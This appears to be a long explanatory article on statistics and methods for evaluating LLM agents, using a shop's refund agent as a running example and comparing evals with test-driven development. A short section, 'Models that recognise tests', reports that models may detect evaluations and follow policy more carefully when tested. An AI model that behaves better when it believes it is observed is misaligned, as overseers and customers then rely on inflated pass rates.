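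By convention, a result is "statistically significant" if its p-value is below 0.05. The shop's gain is not significant by this exact test, but the paired interval excludes zero, which normally means that the gain is significant.

The exact test and the interval give different results because tasks come in whole numbers. In 26 tosses, a split at least as uneven as 19 to 7 has a probability of 2.9 per cent, and one at least as uneven as 18 to 8 has a probability of 7.6 per cent. No split falls in between, so no cut-off can produce false alarms exactly 5 per cent of the time. The exact test keeps them below 5 per cent by requiring at least 19 to 7. The interval replaces the whole-number steps with a smooth bell curve, which puts 18 to 8 just under 5 per cent.

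The same thing happens with real models. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compared two models on 10,042 questions from HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Their scores differed by 0.46 points, with a p-value of 0.049 from the bell curve and 0.054 from the exact test. In simulations with 500 questions, the exact test typically detected a real difference 76 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for the bell curve. A compromise called the *mid-p* test, which counts only half the probability of the observed split, also reached 79 per cent. For the shop, it gives a p-value of 0.052.

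All three figures indicate that the new version is probably better, but the evidence is weak. If one of the broken tasks had been fixed instead, the gain would have been significant even under the exact test. The strength of the evidence depends on how uneven the split between fixed and broken tasks is, as well as on the number of tasks. In an example from *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026), one method fixes 8 of 20 tasks and breaks 1, which gives a p-value of about 0.04 from only nine changes.

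A team can also estimate the probability that the new version is better. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend Bayesian methods partly because these methods can provide that estimate. If the shop considered every ratio of fixes to breaks equally likely before the test, then after 18 fixes and 8 breaks the probability that the new version is better would be 97 per cent. The probability is lower if rewrites of working instructions usually make an agent worse.

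Whether the shop should release the new version depends on how bad a mistake would be. If the new version costs the same to run and the eight broken tasks are minor, releasing it is reasonable. If it costs twice as much, or if it now makes refunds that the policy forbids, the shop should gather more evidence first. Either way, the shop should not report the gain as established or claim that the versions are equally good. It should also choose its statistical test before seeing the results, or it will be tempted to pick the one that gives the answer it wants.

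### What repeated trials can and can't do

Some of the 26 changes may be unrelated to the new instructions, because an agent can pass a task in one run and fail it in the next. Jarmak saw one set-up of a coding agent score 0.054 higher than another on a scale from 0 to 1, partly because it scored 0.300 higher on a single task. After three runs of each set-up, the overall difference was 0.0035 and the difference on that task was zero.

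Wang separates two kinds of noise. *Data noise* comes from which tasks happen to be in the suite, and *prediction noise* comes from the system's variation on a given task. Their variances add up to the total variance. Running each task *K* times and averaging the results divides the prediction variance by *K* but leaves the data variance unchanged.

Miller works through a case in which the tasks' pass probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Data noise then accounts for a third of the variance of a single score, and prediction noise for two-thirds. Running two trials per task reduces the total variance by a third, running four reduces it by half, and no number of trials can reduce it by more than two-thirds.

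Repeated trials help more when a team compares two similar systems. Both tend to find the same tasks hard, so pairing removes much of the data noise and leaves mostly prediction noise. Wang gives typical figures for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, with models that solve about half of them:

| Method | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|
| Separate samples, one trial | 11 points |
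| Paired, one trial | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged over many trials | 2–4 points |

If prediction noise made up three-quarters of the variance in the shop's paired comparison, running five trials per task for each version would reduce the standard error from 2.5 points to 1.6. If the gain were still 5 points, the interval would be about +1.9 to +8.1. Running 1,000 different tasks once each would take the same number of trials and reduce the standard error further, to 1.1 points, but someone would have to write 800 more tasks.

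A team that repeats trials should average the results for each task before calculating the standard error. Treating five trials of each of 200 tasks as if they were 1,000 independent results makes the confidence interval too narrow.

The opposite mistake is to rerun the suite several times and report only how much the total varies. Suppose one model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets 52, and both give the same answers every time. Reruns would show no variation, but Wang points out that either score could easily change by 5 with a different 100 questions. Reruns alone are enough only if the team cares about just those exact tasks, as with a driving test whose questions are published in advance. A suite of past failures that must never return may come close to that case.

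Lowering the temperature to make the agent more predictable can backfire. In one of Miller's examples, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right is spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent across the questions. At temperature 0, the model either always passes or always fails each question. The prediction noise disappears, but the data variance triples, and repeated trials cannot reduce it.

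### How many tasks a comparison needs

A team can work out the size of suite it needs before it runs anything. It chooses the smallest gain that would affect its decision and estimates what share of tasks will change result between versions. For a paired comparison, the formula is:

tasks needed = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (share that change − gain²) ÷ gain²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 per cent. The 0.84 gives the team an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gain if it is real (the test's *power*). If 13 per cent of tasks change result, as in the shop's comparison, detecting a 3-point gain requires 7.84 × (0.13 − 0.0009) ÷ 0.0009, or about 1,125 tasks.

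| Gain to detect | Tasks needed |
|---|---|
| 7 points | 200 |
| 5 points | 400 |
| 3 points | 1,125 |
| 1 point | 10,200 |

The shop's 200 tasks are therefore enough to detect a gain of about 7 points. They would detect a true gain of 5 points only about half the time, and a gain of 3 points about a fifth of the time. A small suite also exaggerates the gains it detects. With 200 tasks, an observed gain has to be at least about 5 points to count as significant, so if the true gain is 3 points, every significant gain overstates it.

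Miller gets a similar figure under slightly different assumptions, 969 questions to detect a 3-point difference, and suggests that new evals should have at least 1,000. The 20 to 50 tasks that Anthropic recommends for a first suite are enough to detect only much larger gains.

The 13 per cent is also an estimate, which the shop should take from earlier comparisons between versions. It includes tasks whose results change only by chance, so averaging several trials per task reduces the number of tasks needed. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, using ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

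Pairing also greatly reduces the number of tasks needed. With separate samples, the shop would need about 3,550 tasks for each version to detect a 3-point gain. Kotawala compared five small open-weight models on four public tests, making 40 comparisons in all, and found that pairing typically cut the required number of questions by more than half. Even so, 11 of the 40 comparisons had too few questions to give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of the size observed. Those 11 included every comparison in which the models scored within 2 points of each other.

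Several free tools do these calculations. Kotawala's *llm-power* handles paired results directly. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a Python library that runs paired tests and estimates sample sizes. The library's quick sample-size formula assumes separate samples, so a team with paired results should use the simulation option, which can account for some questions being harder for both versions.

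General-purpose sample-size calculators can give the wrong number of questions when adapted to paired data. Kotawala tried to adapt five formulas and tools by multiplying their output by a standard correction. In an example that needed 1,028 questions, three of them, including the widely used G*Power, gave 515. The tools were correct for the problem they were built for, but the correction didn't suit their output.

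Jarmak recommends writing down, before the run, the smallest difference that matters, and reporting "no verdict" if the eval couldn't have detected it. Calculating statistical power afterwards from the observed gain doesn't help, because the result is mostly the p-value in another form.

More tasks won't reduce the error that comes from relying on a single LLM judge, as *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) also shows.

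### When tasks come in groups

The formulas so far assume that each task provides separate evidence. Suppose the shop had made its 200 tasks by wording each of 40 situations in five ways. An agent that misunderstands the cracked-kettle policy may fail all five versions of the kettle task, so the shop would learn little more from those five failures than from one.

Statisticians call these groups *clusters*. The variance grows by a factor called the *design effect*:

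design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

Here *m* is the number of tasks in each group, and *ρ* measures how alike the results within a group are, with 0 meaning unrelated and 1 meaning identical. With five tasks per group and a *ρ* of 0.5, the design effect is 3. The 200 tasks are then only as informative as 67 independent ones, and the standard error is √3, or about 1.7, times as large. The shop's paired interval, 0.0 to +10.0, would widen to about −3.6 to +13.6.

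Miller measured the effect with Anthropic's models on DROP, a reading test that asks many questions about each passage. The ordinary standard error was 0.44 points, but the correct one was 1.34, about three times as large. The correct error was 1.9 times the ordinary one on MGSM, which translates the same maths problems into several languages, but only 1.1 times on RACE-H, another reading test. Because the effect varies between tests, a team has to measure it on its own tasks.

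If the groups are the same size, the shop can correct for this by averaging the change within each situation and treating the 40 averages as its data. This measures whether the *changes* between versions are alike within a group, which is what matters in a comparison. In one case Kotawala found, two leading models on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, were 6.6 points apart. Detecting that gap would have taken 432 questions if the questions were independent. But the lead came mainly from certain subjects, and allowing for this raised the number to 13,621, more than the test contains.

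Adding questions from the same few sources helps very little. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) used maths problems made by changing the details in a set of templates. A model's score on 100 problems had a standard deviation between samples of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten. With ten templates, the usual 95 per cent interval contained the target score only 51 per cent of the time.

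The effect was smaller on SWE-bench Verified, where 40 tasks from two software projects were about as informative as 26 chosen at random from the whole set. Qiu also showed that teams can plan for this effect. With public results from ten earlier systems, Qiu's method predicted the increase in standard deviation for a typical new system to within about 3 per cent, as long as the tasks came from at least two projects. The shop could likewise estimate *ρ* from its old runs, which is especially useful when a suite has few groups, because the suite's own results then give little information about how much groups differ.

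### What to do with a small suite

The usual formula for the standard error also relies on there being many tasks. If an agent passes 20 out of 20, the formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 100 to 100 per cent, as though the agent could never fail. If it passes 19, the interval runs from 85 to 105 per cent, but a pass rate can't exceed 100 per cent.

The problem also occurs at less extreme scores. Bowyer and colleagues simulated evals with known pass rates. With 100 tasks, the formula's 95 per cent intervals contained the true rate only 92.5 per cent of the time, and less often with fewer tasks. The simulations included many pass rates near 0 and 100 per cent, where the formula is least accurate, so it should be more accurate for an agent that passes about half its tasks. The *bootstrap*, a popular method that repeatedly resamples the observed results, also gave intervals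 that were too narrow.

For a single pass rate, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval, a formula from 1927, or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating every pass rate as equally likely. The two give almost the same answers:

| Result | Usual formula | Wilson | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 of 20 | 85–105% | 76–99% | 76–99% |
| 20 of 20 | 100–100% | 84–100% | 84–100% |
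| 150 of 200 | 69–81% | 69–80% | 69–80% |

Both take one line of Python, as does the exact test on the shop's 18 fixes and 8 breaks:

```python
from scipy.stats import beta, binomtest

passed, failed = 19, 1
wilson = binomtest(passed, passed + failed).proportion_ci(method="wilson")
bayesian = beta(1 + passed, 1 + failed).interval(0.95)
p_value = binomtest(18, 18 + 8).pvalue   # about 0.076
```

Bowyer and colleagues provide a paired Bayesian method for comparing two versions on a small suite in their free library, *bayes_evals*. They also describe one for grouped tasks. In their simulations, only these methods gave reliable intervals with few tasks. A simpler option is the exact test, which remains valid however few tasks change result. *When Does Memory Help Multi-Trajectory Inference for Tool-Use LLM Agents?* (2026) uses it because the bell-curve version needs about 25 changed tasks. The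 shop has 26 changed tasks, and the two tests still give different results.

### Trying many variants and reporting the best

Teams usually try several new versions. Suppose the shop writes 16 sets of instructions, all exactly as good as the old one. Some will score higher than the old one by luck, and the staff will pick the one with the highest score.

Hu and Tang (2026) calculate the expected size of this effect in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the best of 4 equally good variants will on average appear 1.03 standard errors too good, and the best of 16 will appear 1.77 too good. With the shop's standard error of 2.5 points, the best of 16 would seem to gain about 4.5 points, nearly as much as the shop observed. The errors are not fully independent, because the shop compares every variant with the same run of the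 old version. Hu and Tang's measurements suggest this would reduce the false gain to about 3 points.

They also tested the effect in practice by having small Qwen models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions. Each time, the model produced four candidates and kept the best one if it beat the current version. Each set of instructions was also scored on 600 tasks that weren't used to choose between candidates. When the models used the same 16 tasks for every choice, the final score was 13 to 20 points too high. With 256 tasks, it was 1 to 5 points too high. In related runs, after the first rewrite, only 4 to 39 per cent of new candidates were better than the current version.

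An ordinary significance test doesn't solve the problem, because its 5 per cent limit on false alarms applies only to a single version chosen in advance. If the shop's 18–8 split came from the best of several attempts, the evidence is weaker than a p-value of 0.08 suggests.

The same issue affects rankings of many models. *GameEngineBench* (2026) compared 11 coding-agent set-ups on 110 tasks, which meant 55 pairwise comparisons. Claude Fable 5 solved 21 tasks that GPT-5.5 on its "high" setting did not, while GPT-5.5 solved 8 that Fable did not. Taken alone, that split has a p-value of 0.024. But with 55 comparisons, a few are likely to look significant by chance. A standard correction called Holm's method multiplies the smallest p-value by 55, the next by 54 and so on. It raised this one to 0.482, so *GameEngineBench* counted the two as tied.

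Chandrahas applied the same correction to the published MMLU scores of nine models. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant after allowing for all 36 possible comparisons. Chandrahas had only total scores, so couldn't pair the models' results question by question, which might have shown that some of those three gaps were significant.

*When Does Memory Help Multi-Trajectory Inference for Tool-Use LLM Agents?* does not correct its main p-values for multiple comparisons, partly because several of the comparisons were planned in advance. That is a reasonable argument for a small number of planned tests, but a much weaker one for a team that tries 16 versions and then decides which one to report.

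Checking the results repeatedly creates a similar problem. If the shop adds tasks in small batches and stops as soon as the p-value drops below 0.05, each check is another chance to get a significant result by luck. The shop can avoid this by fixing the number of tasks in advance or by using a test designed for continuous checking, which Kotawala found would need about twice as many questions on MMLU-Pro.

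The simplest way to correct the bias from choosing among many variants is to keep some tasks aside. The shop can pick a winner with its main suite, then run the old version and the winner once on the tasks it kept aside. Hu and Tang found that 64 such tasks removed the bias on average, although individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. To confirm a gain of 5 points, the shop would need about 400 tasks. Once it uses the results to choose another version, it needs new tasks for the next comparison.

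## How far does the comparison with test-driven development hold?

Programmers were writing small automatic tests and rerunning them after every change long before language models existed. Husain borrows their name, "unit tests", for the simplest of Lucy's evals. In *test-driven development* (TDD), the programmer writes the test before the code it checks. Much, but not all, of this carries over to the shop's agent. Souza and Machado (2026), in *Toward Architecture-Aware Evaluation Metrics for LLM Agents*, call TDD "inadequate" for agents because it assumes predictable behaviour, fixed requirements and tests that simply pass or fail.

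### Unit tests and the TDD cycle

A *unit test* runs one small piece of a program and checks the result. Suppose the shop's website needs a function that decides whether a customer has reported damage in time. The first three lines below are the test, and the last two are the function:

```python
def test_refund_window():
    assert can_refund(days=30)
    assert not can_refund(days=31)
def can_refund(days):
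    return days <= 30
```

The word `assert` makes the test fail if the statement after it is false. The programmer first writes and runs the test, which fails because `can_refund` doesn't exist yet. They then write the function, and the test passes. From then on it is a *regression test*, which checks that something that used to work still does. If a colleague later changes `<=` to `<`, the check for day 30 will fail.

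Kent Beck's *Canon TDD* (2023) describes test-driven development, the method his 2002 book made popular. The programmer lists the situations the new behaviour has to handle, turns exactly one of them into a test, and changes the code until that test and all the earlier ones pass. The programmer may then *refactor* the code, tidying it without changing what it does, before moving to the next situation. The usual advice is to keep each cycle to about five minutes.

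Beck also says that a common mistake is to turn the whole list into tests at once. Getting the first test to pass may change a decision that the others depend on. Another common mistake is to copy the program's output into the test as the expected answer, so the test can't catch errors in that output. The shop's staff would make the same mistake if they saved one of the agent's replies as the reference answer without checking it.

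### The same cycle on the refund agent

Suppose the agent refunds a kettle that a customer reported broken 41 days after delivery, because she pleaded with it. The staff could follow Beck's steps:

| Step | What the staff do |
|---|---|
| List the situations | Damage reported on day 30, day 31 and day 41 |
| Write one test | On day 41 the customer pleads, and the records must end with no refund. The agent passes 2 of 10 trials. |
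| Make it pass | They add "Never give a refund after day 30, even if the customer is upset" to the agent's instructions. It passes 10 of 10. |
| Rerun the earlier tests | The agent now refuses a customer who reported damage on day 5 and is asking on day 35 where her money is. The staff reword the instruction to count the days until the customer reports the damage, and both tasks pass. |
| Tidy up | They merge the new sentence with an older one about the 30-day limit and run the whole suite again. |

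Several of TDD's benefits appear here. The tests put the shop's policy in a form the staff can run, so they exposed an instruction that misstated the policy. Each task covers one situation, which made the problem easy to identify. The automatic rerun caught the new fault before it reached any customer, and the original complaint became a permanent test. Rechat similarly has hundreds of these tests, runs them on the kind of automated system programmers use to check ordinary code, and updates them as new failures appear.

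### How CheckList borrowed from software testing

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, brought ideas from software testing to language models with a method called CheckList. Many models at that time did a single job, such as deciding whether a tweet was positive or negative, and researchers judged them mainly by their accuracy on a set of held-out examples. CheckList uses *behavioural testing*, in which the tester checks a program's outputs without looking at how it works inside. For each ability that the model needs, such as understanding negation, the tester tries to write three types of test:

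| Type of test | What it checks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | Simple cases with known answers, as in a unit test | "The food is not poor" is not negative |
| Invariance | A change that shouldn't affect the answer | Replacing "Cuba" with "Canada" in a tweet |
| Directional expectation | A change that should affect the answer in a known way | Adding "You are lame" shouldn't make a tweet more positive |

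These tests found basic faults in commercial products. Google's service gave the wrong answer for 54.2 per cent of sentences like the one about the food, and changed its answer in 20.8 per cent of cases when only the location changed.

Ribeiro and colleagues also asked 18 people with experience of language processing to spend two hours testing a model that decides whether two questions mean the same thing. They split the participants into three equal groups:

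| Help given | Tests written per person | Bugs worth fixing per person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8 | 2.2 |
| A list of abilities to test | 10.2 | 5.5 |
| The list, plus templates for generating examples | 13.5 | 6.2 |

Most of the improvement came with the list of abilities, which suggests that people had trouble thinking of what to test. Each group had only six people, so the small difference between the last two may be due to chance. Participants rated the severity of their own bugs, but someone who hadn't written any of the tests later gave nearly the same ratings overall.

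In a session of about five hours, CheckList also helped the Microsoft team responsible for a commercial model find many new bugs, even though the team had already tested the model extensively.

### Tests that pass and fail without a change

A unit test should give the same result every time it runs on the same code. Programmers call a test *flaky* if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails when nothing has changed, perhaps because it depends on a slow network. *AgentAssay* (2026) cites research that attributes 2 to 16 per cent of test failures in large software projects to flakiness.

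Programmers usually treat a flaky test as faulty and try to make it consistent. With an agent, the variation often comes from the agent itself, so customers will experience it too.

Software engineering partly answers this with statistical tests. If the agent normally passes a task in 95 per cent of trials, the shop could run 20 trials after each change and stop the release if fewer than 17 pass. If nothing had changed, this rule would wrongly stop the release only 1.6 per cent of the time. If the pass rate had dropped to 70 per cent, the rule would stop the release 89 per cent of the time, but if it had dropped only to 90 per cent, the rule would do so just 13 per cent of the time. *AgentAssay* reduces the number of trials with sequential testing, which is designed for checking results repeatedly and can stop once the evidence is clear.

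Test-driven development and evals can also differ in the pass rate they require. In Beck's cycle, all the earlier tests must pass before the programmer moves on. Husain writes that a team testing a language model doesn't necessarily need a 100 per cent pass rate, and should choose one based on the failures it can tolerate. Companies release ordinary software with known bugs too, but they can often describe when each bug occurs. If an agent passes a task 95 per cent of the time, the shop knows that some customers with that request will get the wrong result, but not which ones. The shop may accept this if the failure is an awkward greeting, but not if the agent reveals another customer's address.

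### When there are many right answers

To write the test for `can_refund`, the programmer only had to know the shop's policy. For many programs, the correct result is harder to determine. Software testers call the difficulty of telling correct from incorrect behaviour the *oracle problem*, where an "oracle" is whatever decides if a test has passed. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues) describes it as a bottleneck in automating tests. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* (Kaner) warns that oracles are useful but can lead testers to the wrong decision. An LLM judge is an oracle too, so its mistakes are part of this long-standing problem.

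Language makes the problem worse. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) points out that a request can have many valid responses and that people may disagree about which are correct. Teams also often have few labelled examples, because they can build a product on an existing model without collecting training data.

*Metamorphic testing*, proposed in 1998, lets a tester check a system without knowing the right answer. The tester changes the input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the output, and checks whether it does. CheckList's invariance and directional tests use this idea. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) applies it to agents by comparing the system's final state. The shop could word the cracked-kettle request in two ways and check that both lead to the same refund.

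In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) ran about 560,000 metamorphic tests on three models that are now old, including GPT-4, using 36 kinds of change to the input. In one case, GPT-4 had to decide whether one statement followed from another. It correctly answered that there wasn't enough information to tell, but when the researchers paraphrased the input, it answered that the statement did follow.

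On average, 18 per cent of the tests failed. Cho and colleagues checked 937 failures by hand and found that only about 60 per cent were real faults. In other cases, the change had altered the meaning of the text, or both answers were acceptable. The shop's staff would therefore have to read the failures before acting on them.

Metamorphic tests miss consistent mistakes. An agent that refunds the whole £62 order for both wordings of the kettle request would pass. The shop should also run several trials of each wording, since outcomes can differ by chance.

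Another approach, *property-based testing*, checks that every output follows a rule. For example, the shop could check that no customer gets back more than they paid. Rechat similarly checks that Lucy's messages never contain the internal ID of a database record. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) recommends both property-based and metamorphic testing as starting points for agents, but finds that no complete framework yet covers variation in prompts, models, tools and their surroundings.

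### What a pass implies about untested cases

The test of `can_refund` checks only days 30 and 31, but a pass gives the programmer good reason to expect the right answer on days 12 and 50, because the same comparison handles every number. A pass from a language model is weaker evidence about similar cases. Ribeiro and colleagues tested two research models, BERT and RoBERTa, that got 91.5 and 93.9 per cent of the negation examples in a standard dataset right. The models still failed on 74 and 30 per cent of sentences built like "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great".

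Templates can produce many more variations. In the CheckList user study, participants with templates wrote an average of 198 examples per test, compared with 5 for those with only the list of abilities. But 198 versions of one situation provide much less evidence than 198 different situations.

Tests of ordinary software can't rule out faults they don't check for either. *Code coverage* measures how much of a program the tests run. Chang's *Exploding Software-Engineering Myths* describes research at Microsoft by Nachiappan Nagappan and colleagues, who found that higher coverage was not the best guide to how often a program failed after release. One reason is that customers may rely heavily on the small part of the program that the tests missed.

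Ribeiro and colleagues make a similar point about fairness. The commercial models correctly treated sentences such as "I am a black woman" as neutral, but a model can pass such simple tests and still be unfair.

### One prompt affects every behaviour

A programmer who changes `can_refund` can usually find out which other parts of the program use it. The effects of changing the agent's instructions are harder to trace, because the model processes all of them before every reply. A new sentence about late refunds can change how the agent handles cancellations, just as the shop's earlier rewrite improved handovers but made refunds worse.

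The cause of a failure is also harder to find. Terragni notes that a failed test of ordinary software points to a particular place in the code. With a language model, the cause may lie in the model's billions of numbers, which the team can't inspect and correct one by one, so they may have to work around the fault by rewording the prompt or filtering the output.

Even tidying a prompt is riskier than tidying code. A programmer refactoring code can often see why the new version must do the same thing as the old one. Two versions of an instruction may mean the same to a person and still lead the agent to behave differently, so the staff should rerun the suite even after a change meant only to make the prompt easier to read.

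Developers can avoid some of these problems by building fixed rules into the tools, as the shop might do for identity checks. If the refund tool called `can_refund`, the shop could check the 30-day limit with an ordinary unit test and use evals to check whether the agent explains a refusal properly.

### Models that recognise tests

The function `can_refund` behaves the same way whether a test or the live website calls it. Ordinary software behaves differently during a test only if someone programs it to, as Volkswagen did with engine software that detected emissions tests. A language model may detect a test without being programmed to, perhaps because the customer's name is obviously invented or the order is suspiciously simple. AI companies' safety reports have described signs that some of their recent models can distinguish evaluations from real use.

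If the shop's agent followed the refund policy more carefully when it recognised a test, its pass rate would be too high. Extra trials wouldn't correct this, because they would contain the same clues. The shop can make its test records look more like real ones and check whether the agent behaves the same way in a sample of live conversations.

### Does TDD itself work?

The strongest results in favour of TDD come from case studies in industry. InfoQ's *TDD Improves Quality* (2009) describes how Nagappan and colleagues compared four teams that used TDD, three at Microsoft and one at IBM, with similar teams that didn't. Each pair of teams worked on the same product under the same higher-level manager. Before release, the TDD teams' code had 40 to 90 per cent fewer defects for its size. These teams estimated that TDD had added 15 to 35 per cent to their initial development time. But the teams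 weren't assigned to TDD at random, so those that adopted it may have been more careful to begin with.

Controlled experiments show smaller and less consistent effects. *TDFlow* (2025) summarises a 2003 experiment by George and Williams with 24 professional programmers. The TDD group's code did 18 per cent better on the researchers' tests but took 16 per cent longer to write.

*A Family of Experiments on Test-Driven Development* (Santos, Vegas and colleagues, 2020) reports 12 experiments with 411 students and professionals, none of whom had used TDD before. The participants had two and a half hours for each small programming task, such as calculating the score in a bowling game. They used either TDD or a method with the same short cycles in which they wrote the tests after the code. The researchers then scored each program with tests that the participants hadn't seen.

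Programs written with TDD passed about 7 percentage points fewer of these tests. The 95 per cent interval ran from 14.5 points worse to 0.3 points better, so the difference could be due to chance. *Improving Development Practices through Experimentation* (2018), which combined an experiment at the company Paf with earlier ones, had found that TDD did slightly better than the same alternative. Together, these results suggest that writing the tests first makes little difference for beginners.

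Santos and colleagues suggest several reasons why TDD looks better in case studies. These studies often last months or years, which gives programmers time to get used to TDD. Most also compare it with the "waterfall" approach, in which programmers write the whole system before testing it. TDD's advantage in those studies could therefore come from testing often rather than from writing the tests before the code.

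In *A Dissection of the Test-Driven Development Process* (2016), Fucci, Erdogmus and colleagues recorded how 39 professionals worked on small programming tasks. Shorter and steadier cycles of testing and coding were associated with better code, while the order of the two made no important difference. The measured habits explained only about 12 per cent of the variation in quality. Participants wrote the test first in only about a third of their cycles, on average, so the study can't show what strict TDD would achieve.

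TDD may also have benefits that these quality scores miss. *Studying Test-driven Development and its Retainment Over a Six-month Time Span* (Baldassarre, Caivano and colleagues, 2021) followed 30 students and found no effect of TDD on the quality of their programs or on their productivity. But the students using TDD wrote more tests, and their tests were better at finding faults. Those tests could help whoever changes the program later.

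None of these studies tested evals. At most, they suggest that the shop should make small changes to its agent and test each one promptly. They don't settle whether the shop should write its evals before building a feature, partly because evals are slower to run and less reliable than unit tests.

*From Runnable to Shippable* (2026) suggests how much TDD depends on reliable feedback. In the study, coding agents built web applications using three forms of TDD. With the model MiniMax M3, the most successful form raised accuracy from 65.1 to 87.3 per cent. With Qwen3.5, one form brought a small gain that could have been chance, and the other two lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 4.4 points. Records of the runs showed that Qwen3.5 had given unreliable feedback when it interpreted test failures. The shop has the same reason to check its graders before using their verdicts to decide what to change.

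## Should the evals be written before the system is built?

Suppose the shop wants its agent to handle exchanges as well as refunds. The staff could write the exchange tasks first, then work on the agent until it passes them. Or they could build a rough version, watch it handle some requests, and write tasks for whatever goes wrong. The experiments on test-driven development don't settle which approach is better, and the people who advise on evals disagree.

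### The case for writing them first

Anthropic recommends "eval-driven development", in which a team writes evals for a planned ability before the agent has it, then improves the agent until it does well. One reason is that two engineers can read the same specification and interpret an unusual case differently. If a customer wants to exchange the £38 kettle for a £45 one, one engineer might expect the agent to charge her £7, while the other might expect it to refuse. Whoever writes the task has to fill in the correct final records, so they have to choose an answer before anyone builds the ability. Anthropic adds that a team that waits too long has to work out what success means from a system that is already running.

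The other reason to write evals early is that they can show whether a new model makes a feature work better. Anthropic often builds features that work only "well enough" today, as bets on what models will be able to do in a few months. If the shop's agent passes 4 of 20 exchange tasks now and 16 of 20 with the next model, the staff will know soon after that model's release that their bet was right.

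Anthropic hasn't always written evals first. It began developing its coding agent, Claude Code, by making quick changes based on feedback from employees and users, and added evals later. Bolt, another company Anthropic describes, started building evals when its agent was already widely used. Both products succeeded without evals at the start, though they might have improved faster with them.

### The case for reading transcripts first

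Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Should I practice eval-driven development?*, answer "Generally no". They argue that a language model can fail in endless ways, so a team can't foresee what will break. A team that writes evals for imagined faults may get stuck deciding what to measure and then spend time on scores that have no effect on quality. Husain and Shankar make an exception for a known constraint, such as "never mention competitors", where the team can say exactly what success looks like.

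Their argument is stronger against some evals than others. The exchange task covers only a situation that someone thought of, but it compares the final records with the correct ones, so it would catch a wrong item, a wrong price or a duplicate exchange even if nobody had predicted those failures. An LLM judge that looks for one particular fault, such as a condescending tone, wastes more work if the fault never occurs, because an expert has to label many transcripts to check the judge.

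### Error analysis on the refund agent

Husain and Shankar's alternative is *error analysis*, which means reading transcripts and sorting the failures before deciding what to test. In *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals* (2025), they call it the most important activity in evals.

At the shop, a coding agent could pick about 100 varied refund conversations. Someone who knows the refund process well reads at least 30 of them unaided and writes a short note on anything that went wrong, such as "asked when the money would arrive, got no answer". If a conversation went wrong in several ways, the reader can note only the first, because it may have caused the others. The reader then groups similar notes. The coding agent searches the remaining conversations for similar failures, and the reader accepts or rejects each suggestion. They stop when more conversations reveal no new kinds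 of failure and don't change the groups.

The reader then counts the failures in each group, and the staff decide what to do:

| Failure | Transcripts | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Customer isn't told when the money will arrive | 12 | Make the refund tool email the date, and add a unit test |
| Agent apologises again and again | 9 | Reword the instructions, with no eval |
| Agent refunds the whole order for one damaged item | 7 | Write tasks that check the records |
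| Agent gives store credit instead of refunding the card | 4 | Write tasks that check the records |
| Agent reveals another customer's address | 1 | Restrict what the agent can look up, and write tasks |

The most common failure needs no eval, but the rarest does, because leaking even one address is serious. Staff writing evals before the system was built would probably have thought of the wrong refunds, but they might have missed the question about when the money would arrive, since the agent had made the correct refund and its job looked finished.

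The counts help the staff set priorities, but they aren't failure rates. The coding agent chose varied conversations, which may not be typical, and then looked for more of the failures it already knew about. Noting only the first failure in each conversation also undercounts failures that tend to come late. To estimate how often customers meet each problem, the shop would need a random sample. Even a random sample of 100 conversations would have a 37 per cent chance of missing a failure that affects one conversation in 100.

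### Husain's trial of Anthropic's tool

In September 2026, Husain reviewed a tool for building evals that Anthropic had added to Claude Code. He and Isaac Flath tried it on conversations from the apartment-leasing assistant. The tool listed several possible failures and prompted them to choose one immediately to turn into an eval. The recommended choice was breaking the rules for transferring a caller to a person. They hadn't yet read the conversations, so they couldn't tell whether the assistant broke those rules or whether doing so mattered. They accepted the recommendation because they expected most users would, and got the grader that combined four rules in one verdict.

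Husain said the tool was the best at finding problems that he had seen from a tool working in roughly one pass. It found faults in handovers, formatting and voice calls that other automatic tools had missed. He also agreed with much of Anthropic's written advice about the tool, including the importance of looking at data, but he still recommended waiting before using it. The tool's author has since told Husain that he will update the tool in response.

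The assistant already existed, so this wasn't a test of writing evals before building a system. Husain objected to having to choose an eval before a person had read the conversations. That would matter less if the tool's choices were as good as an expert's, but his review doesn't compare them with the results of a full error analysis on the same conversations. He also has a stake in the answer, because he and Shankar published the instructions for coding agents that he prefers, in *Evals Skills for Coding Agents* (2026), and they teach a course on evals.

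### Why criteria change during grading

Reading output first also matters because people may not know exactly what they want until they have seen some. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues observed this in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), a study of nine practitioners who all had experience building products on language models. Shankar also writes with Husain, so the study is not independent support for their advice.

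The participants used a tool called EvalGen to build graders for a simple system. The system used GPT-3.5 Turbo to pick out up to three well-known names from each of 100 tweets and write a sentence about each name. Participants worked for up to 40 minutes and described their thinking aloud. They could ask the tool to suggest criteria, write their own, or begin by marking outputs as good or bad. Seven began with criteria and two began by marking outputs.

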